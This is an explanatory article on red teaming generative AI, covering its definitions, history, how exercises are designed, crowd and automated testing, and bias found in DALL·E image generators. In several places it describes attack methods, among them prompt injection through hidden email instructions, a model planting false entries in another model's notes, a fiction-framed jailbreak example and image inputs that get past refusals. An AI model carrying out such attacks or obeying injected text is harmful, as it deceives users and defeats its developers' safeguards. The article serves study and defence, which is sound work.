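# Red teaming in generative AI development: what it can catch and what it cannot fix

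## What is red teaming, and where does it fit in building a generative model?

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail so that the people who build or oversee it learn of the failure before users or attackers do. In artificial intelligence, the testers are people or other AI models, and the system is usually a generative model, a program that produces text, images or other media in response to a request called a prompt. One tester might look for wording that gets a chatbot to give instructions it normally refuses to give. Another might repeatedly ask an image generator for "an engineer" to see whether it ever draws a woman. A finding is a failure that a red team produces and reports, together with the input and conditions that caused it. A mitigation is any change meant to make that failure rarer or less harmful.

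### How developers build a generative model

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the development of a generative model into six stages, which overlap in practice. Developers first collect training data, much of it from the internet, and remove duplicates and some of the harmful material. In the main training stage, called pre-training, a text model typically learns to predict the next piece of a text, while many image generators learn to recover a picture from random noise. Whenever the model gets something wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language or how things look, along with any skews in its data. Developers have not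 yet trained it to answer questions helpfully or to refuse requests.

During post-training, people write good answers for the model to imitate, or compare pairs of its answers so that training can reward the kind they prefer. The model gradually learns to follow instructions and to refuse some requests. Developers alternate between this training and tests until they are satisfied with the results.

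Developers then build the model into a product. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that puts several models behind a chat window and adds other parts, such as web access. Products often include a safety filter, a separate classifier or rule that checks prompts or outputs and blocks some of them. Either the model's own training or the filter can stop a harmful answer. A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets a model to produce what its training or safety filters are meant to prevent. After release, developers monitor how people use the product and keep updating it.

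Testing can happen at any of these points, though testers learn different things at each. Before training there is no model to prompt, so testers inspect the data. Once a model exists, they can test it on its own or inside the finished product. *What is Red Teaming?* (2023), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes Microsoft's work on Bing Chat, which shows why a company might do both. In late 2022, more than 20 Microsoft specialists, from lawyers to security engineers, probed OpenAI's GPT-4 model without any of Microsoft's own mitigations, to find as many kinds of failure as they could. When Bing Chat, the first Microsoft product built on GPT-4, began to mature, more than 50 specialists tested the application in weekly rounds with mitigations built in. They started from the list of risks from the first round and still found new ones.

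Testing can also take place during post-training. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (July 2026) described an OpenAI model that attacks other models while they learn to defend themselves, with both sides improving over many rounds. OpenAI aimed it mainly at prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other text that a model will read. GPT-Red found a kind of injection its makers had not seen before. It inserted a false entry into the notes that another model keeps while working through a problem, and that model acted on the entry as though it had already checked it. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI trained it against GPT-Red.

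Companies now routinely test generative models at several stages. The November 2026 Business Standard article *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that companies are investing in evaluations they can run throughout development instead of relying on a final check before launch.

### From war games to chatbots

The idea of red teaming is much older than computers. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), a study based on 26 interviews and visits to public testing events, traces it to the devil's advocates of the Roman Catholic Church and to military war games. The name came later. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reports that the US military was formally using "red team" by the 1960s for the group that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour, while a blue team represented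 the United States.

Computer security borrowed both the term and the role-play. In the 1980s governments and the press mostly portrayed hackers as criminals. In 1998 the US Senate invited members of L0pht, a hacker collective, to testify about the need for stronger security, and over time many hackers took jobs attacking systems at the owners' request. A security red team imitates a real attacker and tries to gain access it has not been given. Singh and colleagues distinguish this from a penetration test, which measures the risks in the exploitable parts of a system. A red team looks at the whole organisation, including its staff and procedures, so getting a password by phoning the help desk also counts as a finding.

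Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018 and extended its work beyond security holes to problems such as offensive or false content. In 2022 other developers published red teaming exercises. DeepMind used one language model to write test questions for another, OpenAI had experts probe its image generator DALL·E 2, and Anthropic asked crowdworkers to provoke harmful replies from its models.

Security teams mostly test for intrusion, and it is usually clear whether a tester got into the payroll database. AI red teams also look for harmful, biased or false output, which a generative model can produce without any break-in. A chatbot might invent a court ruling, or an image generator might draw every nurse as a woman. In both cases the system is generating output as it normally does, and the output itself is the failure. Someone therefore has to decide which outputs count as bad.

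There may be no attacker, as when someone types "a nurse at work" because they want a picture of a nurse. Security practitioners have well-developed methods for anticipating what attackers will do, but much less developed ones for ordinary users. "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users," one practitioner told Singh and colleagues. Another said that companies used to worry about what users posted, but a model's output can sound like the company itself speaking, so it calls for a higher standard.

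### A disputed definition

In 2023 the Frontier Model Forum complained of "a lack of clarity on how to define 'AI red teaming'" and defined it as a structured process for probing AI systems and products for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024), a submission to the US standards agency, adopts the same definition.

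The official American wording can be traced to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a collaboration between industry, academia and nonprofits, which described a red team exercise as a "structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in a plan, organisation or technical system. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 used nearly the same phrase, limited it to AI systems, and gave "harmful or discriminatory outputs" as an example of what testers should find. The order was no longer in force by March 2025, when the standards agency published its current glossary in Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), *Adversarial Machine Learning*. The glossary keeps the phrase "structured testing effort" but drops the mention of harmful or discriminatory outputs. It still includes "undesirable system behaviors", which could easily cover a biased image, so the change looks more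 like a shift of emphasis than an exclusion.

People in the field disagree about what counts as red teaming. A cybersecurity practitioner told Singh et al. that colleagues get irritated when work on fairness or transparency is called red teaming, and respond that "that's not really red-teaming". *It's Time to Rethink Red Teaming*, by Scale AI, a company that tests models and supplies training data, makes a related argument that testers should start from realistic threats to a particular product, such as fraud or leaked data, and spend less effort on abstract social biases. Singh et al. disagree. They argue that established red teaming was always a mixture of methods united by critical thinking, and that AI red teaming is now narrower than its military and security predecessors because testers do little besides type prompts.

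The narrow usage has an advantage, since it is easier to decide whether an attacker succeeded than whether an output is unfair. But it would leave out harms that reach ordinary users with no attacker present, and developers have not accepted that limit in practice. OpenAI explicitly includes harmless requests that lead to harmful outputs. The broad usage therefore describes more accurately what AI red teams do. A common vocabulary may still emerge. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, a technical specification that the two international standards bodies began in April 2025, covers definitions and terminology for AI red teaming.

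### How red teaming differs from a benchmark and an audit

Developers use at least two other kinds of test alongside red teaming, and people often confuse them.

Red teaming can show that a failure is possible. If a chatbot explains how to build a weapon in one conversation, that proves it can happen. But testers cannot guarantee that no weaknesses exist, as *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025) from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out. A few successful attempts also don't show how common a failure is, because the testers were looking for it.

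A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with a fixed scoring rule, and it measures how often a failure occurs on those inputs. Because the inputs and the rule stay the same, a developer can compare this month's model with last month's by their scores. But people can put an almost unlimited range of requests to a generative model, and the score covers only the ones in the set.

An audit systematically measures a system's behaviour over many outputs, and can show how those outputs are distributed. It is often done by outsiders. Official definitions usually add a standard to measure against. In the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Terms and definitions*, for instance, an AI audit determines whether a system meets the requirements of a normative framework. Audits are hard to do without when testing for demographic bias, because only counting will reveal a skewed distribution.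 A single picture of a male doctor is not a failure, but if 990 out of 1,000 pictures of doctors show men, there is probably something to explain.

Red teaming overlaps somewhat with the other methods. An automated red team can produce enough outputs to count failures, and when DeepMind tested its Gopher language model this way, it looked for problems including bias in how the model treated different groups. The other methods also use red-team results, which OpenAI describes as "seeds". Experts find a few examples of a problem, developers generate many more like them, and specialists label a set that can be used to test later models.

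There is also a practical reason to keep red teaming separate from audits. Feffer and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier security writers that red teaming "is not an audit", and that treating it as one could make people share less about possible weaknesses. Engineers who expect to be evaluated have a reason to keep quiet about the part of the system that worries them most.

### The cycle from threat to release

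A test is useful to a developer only as part of a longer process. The Frontier Model Forum describes a loop in which testers probe, others measure the problem and put mitigations in place, and the developer then runs the evaluations again. With the start and the end included, the cycle has six steps:

1. Set a threat model, which is a statement of who might cause harm, what they want, and what access and resources they have. Where the concern is bias, the "who" may be an ordinary user with an ordinary request.
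2. Probe the system for failures that fit the threat model, changing the approach in response to what comes back.
3. Report the finding, with the input and conditions that caused it. If the testers made repeated attempts, they can add an attack success rate, the share of attempts judged to have produced the unwanted behaviour. The judge may be a person, a rule or another model.
4. Choose a mitigation, which might change the data, the training, the filters, the product or who has access to it.
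5. Retest, to see whether the mitigation worked and whether it broke anything else.
6. Decide whether to release the system, restrict it or hold it back.

In an invented example, a chatbot refuses to explain how to disable a home alarm. A tester playing a burglar with a free account asks for the explanation as part of a scene in a crime novel, and the chatbot gives it in 14 of 20 attempts, an attack success rate of 70%. The developer uses post-training to teach the chatbot to refuse such requests, and the same prompts then succeed in 1 of 20 attempts. The product's managers release the chatbot with a note of the remaining risk and a plan to watch for new variants of the attack.

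Red teaming proper covers only the first three steps. CSET says that security testing in general "does not improve security, it only attempts to measure it". In the example, the tester's work ended with the 14 successes out of 20, and the chatbot was still as easy to fool as before. GPT-Red greatly shortens the time between finding a weakness and fixing it, but the two steps remain distinct. The attacking model supplies the attacks, and the mitigation is the training that the other models receive against them. Red teamers may return for the retest, but the developer chooses the mitigation and decides on the release. At OpenAI, the company's leadership makes the release decision and considers the red team's results among other things.

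## How is a red-teaming exercise run, and how do its choices shape what it finds?

OpenAI calls a red-teaming exercise with a defined scope a campaign. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) divides campaigns with outside testers into four steps. The company chooses testers to suit its open questions and threat models, decides which version of the model they will get, gives them an interface and instructions, and turns their results into data and repeatable tests. Choices at every step make some failures easier to find than others.

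### Deciding what to look for

Nobody can test a general-purpose model for everything, so someone has to choose which areas to test. At OpenAI, internal teams usually make the first selection because they have seen early test results and know where the new model is likely to be stronger. Ideally they give each area a starting question that specifies the risk, who it affects and who poses it. Under bias and fairness, they might ask whether the model treats people differently by race or religion when someone uses it to help with hiring or lending decisions. Outside experts can then add areas or make the questions more specific. Priorities also depend on the product. OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act autonomously for GPT-4, but was more concerned with misleading pictures and how the model represented people for the image generator DALL·E 3.

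*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team breaks a threat into the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. Suppose the system is an assistant that summarises a user's emails. The actor is a scammer, and the technique is to send an email with hidden instructions. The weakness is that language models often fail to separate their instructions from the text they are reading. The impact might be that the assistant shows the user a malicious link, and the user clicks on it and installs malware.

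The actor does not have to mean harm. When the team tested an image generator for gender bias, the actor was an average user who asked for pictures of people, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without mentioning gender. The testers sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker forces it, yet most safety research assumes an attacker.

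They recommend starting from the impact and working backwards to the ways someone could cause it. The system's capabilities and use both matter. There is little point in testing a small model with encoded messages it cannot read. The same model could help a novelist or summarise patient records, and mistakes in the patient summaries would be much more serious. This is a sensible way to spend limited time, but it depends on the team imagining the right impacts. CSET points out that a company planning an exercise is predicting how its model will affect the world, and that those predictions shape the choice of testers, the scenarios and the blind spots.

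The team also has to decide how much of the product to test. Microsoft's testers found that an outdated software component in a video-processing application could let an attacker reach internal resources, which they would not have discovered by chatting with the model. In another test, of a model that accepts both text and pictures, they got past its refusals much more easily with pictures. A team that tested only text would have overestimated the model's safety.

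One of Microsoft's eight lessons is that red teaming is not safety benchmarking. Benchmarks measure known harms, but a model with new abilities may cause harms for which no test set exists. To explore how someone could misuse a persuasive model, Microsoft's red team connected one to speech software and built a demonstration of a fully automated scam. Other teams at Microsoft run the standard benchmarks.

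### Access, instructions and records

Testers who get an early model without mitigations can learn what it is capable of, and their findings may inform the first rounds of post-training. But such a model is harder to use and behaves differently from the eventual product, so some findings will be out of date by release. A later version with refusals and safety filters lets testers look for gaps in those protections, though it may still lack the monitoring and account bans of the live service. Only the released product has all of these protections, and by then the public is using it too. CSET suggests that an exercise meant to test a model's protections should perhaps always include an unprotected version for comparison. Otherwise, when an attack fails, it is hard to tell whether the protections stopped it or the model was never able to do what the attacker wanted.

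The interface also affects what testers find. An API lets them send thousands of prompts, the consumer product shows them what a user would experience, and a specialised platform can display several outputs side by side. Ahmad and colleagues note that a chat window encourages exploration, while a data-labelling screen steers testers towards narrower tasks and produces tidier data.

For exploratory work, OpenAI often gives testers open-ended instructions. In more structured campaigns, it may specify the areas to test, the threat models and the report format. Testers usually record the prompt and the output, the type of problem, how serious they think it is and why. OpenAI's staff then check whether an existing policy covers the example. If none does, they decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave.

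GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations, shows why open-ended testing is useful. Testers found that it sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice, which could help a fraudster and was not what the product was meant to do. OpenAI used the testers' recordings to develop mitigations and a test that detects when the model departs from its approved voices.

Outsiders often get much less detail than the testers recorded. *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, an interview study by Ji and Shea-Blymyer presented at the 2026 DEF CON hacker conference, describes red teams' reporting as inconsistent and short of what the field needs in order to improve.

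### Experts, crowds and machines

Experts are most useful where a layperson could not recognise a failure. OpenAI asked scientists to examine how well its o1 models wrote procedures for biology experiments, and Microsoft has brought in specialists to assess material that neither its own staff nor a language model could judge. External experts also have less reason than employees to be lenient about the product. But they are expensive, and the developer's choice of experts affects what they look for. As models improve, fewer people will know enough to judge the most advanced answers.

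Crowdworkers can make far more attempts. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic recruited 324 people in the United States, most of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The workers held open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and tried to "make the AI behave badly". At each turn they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, which doubled the chance of catching a failure and produced training data. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined. Afterwards the workers rated their own success from 0 to 4. Those on Mechanical Turk earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations.

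The workers made 38,961 attacks without knowing which model they were talking to, and uncovered problems ranging from offensive language to subtler unethical advice. Anthropic was comparing four types of model in three sizes. It found that models trained on human feedback to be helpful and harmless became harder to attack as they got larger, while the other types showed no such trend. The hardest to attack at any size was a system that generated 16 replies and showed only the two it scored as least harmful, although it tended to stay harmless by being evasive.

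The coverage was narrower than the number of attacks suggests. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Anthropic did not know what subjects the workers were expert in, and it encouraged them to choose topics they would not find too upsetting, which probably meant less testing of the most unpleasant subjects. In their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues report that some testers with limited time kept returning to the same type of harm because it was easy to produce.

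Public events bring in people developers would not have thought to hire. In 2023 DEF CON hosted a challenge in which attendees tried to get unwanted output from various language models. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes it as a high-profile partnership with the White House, with prompting challenges open to a broad public. Each attendee could complete only one task, and Feffer and colleagues put the time per task in crowdsourced exercises at about 30 to 50 minutes. That is long enough for a newcomer to find an easy failure but too short to find one that takes days of work. The 2024 event was more procedural and was meant to imitate a realistic evaluation of a language model.

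Automation removes most of the limits on the number of tests. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used DeepMind's Gopher model to write questions for a chatbot also built on Gopher, and a smaller model to flag offensive replies. Half a million questions produced 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. When the researchers trained the questioning model to provoke offensive replies more often, the rate rose above 40%. But the model had found one pattern that worked and kept repeating it, so 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible".

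The machine's questions were also less often offensive themselves. Only 2.3% of its first half million were, compared with 36% of those from paid human attackers in an earlier dataset. The human attackers were better at showing how the chatbot responded to provocation, while the machine showed that the chatbot could turn offensive after an innocent question. Perez and colleagues concluded that the two methods complement each other.

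The quality of an automated exercise depends on its judge, which can leave real failures out of the report or count harmless replies as failures. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), none of the human participants drew out a reply that a classifier rated as more than 50% likely to be toxic, while the automated tester drew out many. One of these, rated 99% likely to be toxic, was a polite reply explaining that cats cannot be friends with humans. It is hard to know how many of the others were just as harmless.

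OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) acknowledges that automated attackers often repeat known strategies or try new ones that fail. The company began rewarding its attacking model for trying attacks unlike its earlier ones, as well as for succeeding. By 2026, GPT-Red had found a type of prompt injection that was new to its makers, so automated testers can now discover at least some attacks on their own.

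Microsoft uses automation heavily. Its open-source toolkit, PyRIT, can write variations on a prompt, run attacks and score the results. A team can also repeat an attack many times to estimate how often it works. But ready-made tools have a drawback, which is that each has a threat model built in. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design*, which draws on a review of 23 tools and related resources, gives the example of a tool that tries to trick an AI office assistant into emailing out confidential information. A team using it would learn little about whether the same assistant might destroy important systems without any attacker involved.

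Bullwinkel and colleagues still consider human testers essential, especially where harm depends on culture or emotion. Microsoft's testers have played users who were grieving or thinking about self-harm. They are working with psychologists and doctors on guidelines for judging the replies. When Microsoft tested a model post-trained only in English, the safety training carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The team still wants testers to reconsider what counts as harmful in each culture.

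### How much past exercises differed

The 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues covered six exercises: the tests of Bing Chat, GPT-4, Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the 2023 DEF CON challenge. One of the Claude exercises focused on national security, while others looked for almost anything harmful. Some developers ran a single round, and others used early results to decide where to look next. Two exercises lasted six or seven months.

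Three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, but only Anthropic's crowdworker study released its full set of attacks. None disclosed its complete costs. All six found problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model. The developers described mitigations, often in too little detail for an outsider to tell whether the mitigations worked.

Feffer and colleagues also reviewed 104 research papers. In 20 of these, people did the testing by hand, and in 42 they had help from AI. Another 14 used automated searches that repeatedly altered a prompt, and 28 targeted a particular part of a model or its training. Some researchers assumed an attacker who could only type prompts, while others assumed one who could tamper with the training data.

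Two thirds of the papers (69) dealt only with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech. Just 19 concentrated on harms that the survey treats as unacceptable in any context, such as leaking private information. Feffer and colleagues argue that this emphasis takes attention away from the clearer dangers. They have a point, but harms that are hard to define, such as demographic bias, may still affect many people.

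### What happens when only the instructions change

The survey also identified a trade-off between vague and specific instructions. Vague instructions leave testers free to find the unexpected but may produce findings of little practical relevance, while specific ones can steer testers towards what the organiser already had in mind. Two years later, *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the wording matters.

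They first reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and 190 automated, and found thirteen dimensions along which the instructions varied. Four concern the content: how precisely the instructions name the risk, how long they are, whether they give examples, and whether they define harm. The other nine concern the set-up:

- the testers' expertise
- the system under test and the way testers reach it
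- rules of conduct
- the testers' role
- the method of evaluation
- the required format
- limits on time and other resources
- whether testers work at the same time
- incentives

Instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words, and time limits ranged from half an hour to two weeks. Two exercises could test the same system for the same harm with instructions that had almost nothing in common.

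For the experiment, the researchers took five real sets of instructions for human testers, including those from Anthropic's crowdworker study. A language model rewrote each set for three types of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies and minds) at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets. For physical harm, the broadest version named only physical harm, the middle one named loss of life, and the most specific added instructions for making a particular poison.

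The same attacking model then wrote 100 prompts from each set, and an existing automated method refined them against five target models. This produced 22,500 attempts, of which 20,812 gave usable results. Another model scored each reply on a ten-point scale, and the researchers counted six or more as a success.

| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Risk named broadly / at the middle level / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
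| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

Examples made the largest difference in the raw rates. Feffer and colleagues suggest that the attacking model could imitate them, whereas a formal definition of harm may have triggered refusals. Medium-length instructions did worst, perhaps because they restricted the attacking model without giving it much useful information. Long instructions had the highest raw rate, but short ones did better once the researchers adjusted for the other factors.

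The effect of naming a specific risk depended on the type of harm. For physical harm and harm to autonomy, attacks succeeded steadily less often as the instructions became more specific. The most specific instructions worked best only for psychological harm. On physical harm, attacks on GLM-5.2, a well-guarded target, succeeded in 13.9% of attempts under the broad instructions but 5.3% under the most specific ones. The model seems to have detected and refused the most dangerous requests, while vaguer ones got through.

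A higher success rate does not necessarily mean a better exercise. A mildly harmful reply and a dangerous one count equally toward the rate if both pass the threshold. A developer worried about poisons would learn more from an exercise focused on them that had few successes than from a broad one that had many successes on other subjects.

On average, changing the type of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, almost as much as changing the target model, which shifted them by a factor of about 1.31. The main patterns also held when a proprietary frontier model was the attacker and when it was the target.

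The evidence is stronger for some of these effects than for others. The researchers deliberately varied the type of harm and the level of detail, but they only recorded the length, examples and definitions that each set of instructions happened to have. With only five original documents, some other difference between them could explain part of the result. The testers were also all AI agents, and people may respond to instructions quite differently. For example, a definition of harm might well give a human tester ideas, and it is unlikely to make them refuse the job. Feffer and colleagues present the work as a reason to run studies with people, not as a replacement for them.

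### Inherited ideas of harm

Many testers start from prompts that someone else wrote. These often come from red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts or conversations meant to provoke failures. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners, of whom 12 had created their own datasets and 10 had reused existing ones. Those who reused a dataset usually adopted its definition of harm and rarely questioned it. One practitioner found that most of the more than 100 harmful actions listed in a popular dataset were rewordings of the same few.

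People who build their own datasets also have to choose what to include. One practitioner prioritized illegal activities over fake news about celebrities because the illegal activities seemed more serious. Another, working on social stigmas, kept those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. A third was unsure whether to count prompts about smoking cannabis as harmful, because the law differed between the practitioner's home country and the country where the research took place.

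Nineteen of the 22 interviewees worked only with single exchanges, one prompt and one reply, so they could miss harms that build up over a long conversation. All 22 had a background in computer science, and none had worked with experts from other fields on red teaming. They seldom asked who might be at particular risk, such as children or older people. Most were academics and only three came from industry, so the interviews are weaker evidence of what happens inside large companies. But public datasets are widely used, and their gaps can carry over into the work that relies on them.

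### What this means for coverage

Testers mostly find the kinds of harm the organisers told them to look for. If they find few failures of some kind, the model may be safe in that respect, or the testers may have been told to look for other things. To help readers judge, Feffer and colleagues want developers to publish the instructions along with the results. If releasing the full text would be risky, they want developers to at least describe the instructions along the thirteen dimensions. In their earlier survey, they also asked developers to name the important areas they had knowingly left untested.

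Open-ended testing adds some variety to what red teams find, as the discovery of GPT-4o's voice imitation shows. But testers who are short of time may go for whatever is easiest to break, so a developer that wants breadth has to plan for it by letting some testers explore freely and assigning others to neglected subjects. This planning is particularly important for bias, which a tester looking for forbidden content could easily overlook.

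## What has testing found in image generators, and what happened to the bias it found?

Developers have known about demographic bias in image generators since at least 2022, when OpenAI was preparing to release DALL·E 2, and there have been several attempts to fix it since then.

### The first testers of DALL·E 2

In February 2022 OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to red-team the model. According to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), one of their main suggestions was to let only trusted users try it at first. OpenAI agreed, and soon after the preview began in April, about 400 employees, board members, and hand-picked academics and artists had access, for non-commercial use only. OpenAI had been less careful with its earlier text model GPT-3. It let a vetted group of companies use GPT-3 commercially despite knowing that the model disproportionately associated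 Muslims with violence.

When OpenAI previewed DALL·E 2, it published a document on the model's risks and limitations, including pictures that showed bias by race and gender. Vice reported that the prompt "CEO" produced images of white-looking men and "nurse" produced images of women. OpenAI described the analysis as preliminary and offered no solution. Miles Brundage, its head of policy research, told Vox that nobody in the industry had a foolproof answer to bias, so much of the work consisted of telling users about the remaining problems.

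Limiting access reduced the number of people who would see biased images and gave OpenAI time to learn from those who did, but it did not change the model. By mid-May, users had made more than 3 million images, and OpenAI announced in its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) that it would admit up to 1,000 new people a week. Some early users flagged biased images, which OpenAI later used to design and evaluate a fix.

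### How a safety measure made the bias worse

Some of the bias in DALL·E 2 came from OpenAI's attempt to make the model safer. The training data was hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the internet, and before training, OpenAI used automated classifiers to remove violent and sexual ones. It set the classifiers to remove too much rather than too little, because it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. They removed roughly 5% of the dataset, and most of those pictures did not break OpenAI's rules.

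To see what the filters did, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image model, with the same settings, one on the full dataset and the other on the filtered one. The filtered model produced less explicit content, as intended, but it was also more biased. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, while the filtered model drew almost only men. This is called bias amplification, meaning that output is more skewed than a stated baseline, in this case the unfiltered model's output.

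OpenAI suspected two causes. The dataset may have shown women in sexual contexts more often than men, and the classifiers may have been biased. Either would lead the filters to remove more pictures of women.

OpenAI checked this by counting a handful of words in the captions before and after filtering. The filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% but that of "man" by only 6%. If each word had started with 1,000 captions, 860 with "woman" and 940 with "man" would remain, and women's share would have fallen from 50% to just under 48%. That seems small compared with the change in the pictures of CEOs, so the counts confirm the direction of the effect but don't explain its size. The loss may have been greater for some kinds of picture, since the counts cover every subject at once, or the model may have exaggerated a small difference.

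### Reweighting the data

OpenAI wanted to keep the filters but undo their effect on who appeared in the pictures. It illustrated its method with a dataset made up of equal numbers of cat and dog pictures. Suppose a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. From 100 pictures of each, 50 cats and 25 dogs remain, so a model trained on them will probably draw too many cats. Doubling the loss, or training error, for every dog picture has the same effect as showing the model each one twice, which restores the balance between cats and dogs.

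In a real dataset nobody can list every category that a filter has thinned out. OpenAI therefore trained a classifier on an equal mix of pictures from the unfiltered and filtered datasets, and had it estimate which dataset each picture came from. The estimate gives the number of times a picture should count in training:

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives a picture a probability of 0.8 of coming from the unfiltered data, the probability that it came from the filtered data is 0.2, and the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Pictures of that kind are four times as common in the unfiltered data, so each one the filter kept counts four times.

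The formula gives the right answer for the pets. Dogs make up 1/2 of the unfiltered data and 1/3 of the filtered data, so in an equal mix of the two, a picture of a dog has a probability of (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6 of being from the unfiltered data. Its weight is therefore 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The same calculation gives cats a weight of 0.75, so each dog counts twice as much as each cat, as before.

The method works only if the classifier is not too accurate. A classifier that had learned exactly which pictures the filter removes would give all the remaining pictures the same weight, because they had all passed the filter, and so would not correct the bias. OpenAI used a simple classifier that could pick up broad categories but could not classify individual pictures with confidence.

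When OpenAI trained its filtered model further with the new weights, the model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the examples of bias OpenAI had found earlier. The reductions in the caption counts also shrank, from 14% and 6% to 1% and –1%, the last being a small increase. OpenAI's post switches the two words from their earlier order here, attaching the 14% to "man" and the 6% to "woman". If the new figures follow the original order, "woman" became 1% rarer and "man" 1% more common.

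The reweighting worked, but it could remove only the bias that the filter had added to DALL·E 2. The unfiltered model also drew more men than women as CEOs, and OpenAI expected that most of this reflected the training data. It described bias in the original data as a difficult problem beyond the scope of the work.

### Changing the prompt instead of the model

In July 2022 OpenAI announced another repair, which took effect when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". After the change, users in an internal evaluation were 12 times more likely to say that DALL·E's images included people of diverse backgrounds. This figure measures what users noticed, not how many of the pictures showed women or people of any particular race. It also comes without a starting percentage, so the increase could have been from 1% to 12% of users or from 8% to 96%.

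OpenAI did not explain how the technique worked, but users soon found out. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022) describes how Richard Zhang of Adobe Research entered the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says". DALL·E 2 drew a Black woman holding a sign that said "BLACK". The system had apparently added the word to the end of the prompt. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the system added a race and gender to prompts that didn't specify them, "with weights based on the world's population".

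The company declined to let New Scientist run its own tests. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute objected to the secrecy, which made it hard for the public to judge the model. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the change "a sticking plaster" that made the system seem less biased without addressing the social cause. The technical part of that criticism is fair, since the model's own associations did not change. But a user who asked for a picture of a firefighter would still have seen a wider range of people.

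Outside researchers continued to find a gender skew. For *Stable Bias*, an audit presented in 2023, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues asked DALL·E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, for portraits of people in 146 professions. They had another model caption the pictures, then counted the captions that mentioned a man or a woman. Only 20% of the gendered captions for DALL·E 2's pictures mentioned a woman, compared with 38% and 33% for the two versions of Stable Diffusion. Women's average share of these jobs was 47%, according to US labour statistics. The researchers tested each system as a whole, so they could not isolate the effect of OpenAI's change to the prompts.

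### DALL·E 3 and the side effects of rewriting

OpenAI tried several repairs together in the next version. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), OpenAI's public report on the model's tests, risks and mitigations at release, first describes a change to the training data. The company relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent pictures and added narrower ones for the worst material, such as graphic sexualisation. This kept more pictures of women in the dataset, which addressed the cause of the earlier amplification more directly than reweighting had.

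An early trial nevertheless found a new skew, as the pictures tended to show people who were white, young and female. At least for gender, the default had moved away from the male bosses of the year before, but the two results are not comparable because the trial counted everything users requested, while the earlier test covered one job title.

OpenAI again responded by changing the prompts. Users reached DALL·E 3 through ChatGPT, which already expanded short requests into detailed descriptions, and OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's instructions so that it would describe a more diverse range of people. After the tuning, a request for "a portrait of a veterinarian" produced more varied vets. But in early versions, the rewritten prompts sometimes added people to scenes that had none or gave human characteristics to nonhuman things. Describing one person could also change how another looked. When a prompt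 described a guitarist as Asian, the violinist next to him tended to look Asian too, though describing the guitarist as African had no such effect.

OpenAI compared six versions of the rewriting system on a test of its preferred behaviour. The scores are meaningful only relative to each other. The untuned system scored 60.8, and the one with tuned instructions scored 64.0. Adding a second model to revise the rewritten prompts raised the score to as much as 77.1. OpenAI launched with the version that scored 64.0 because the higher-scoring ones made the product slower and more complicated.

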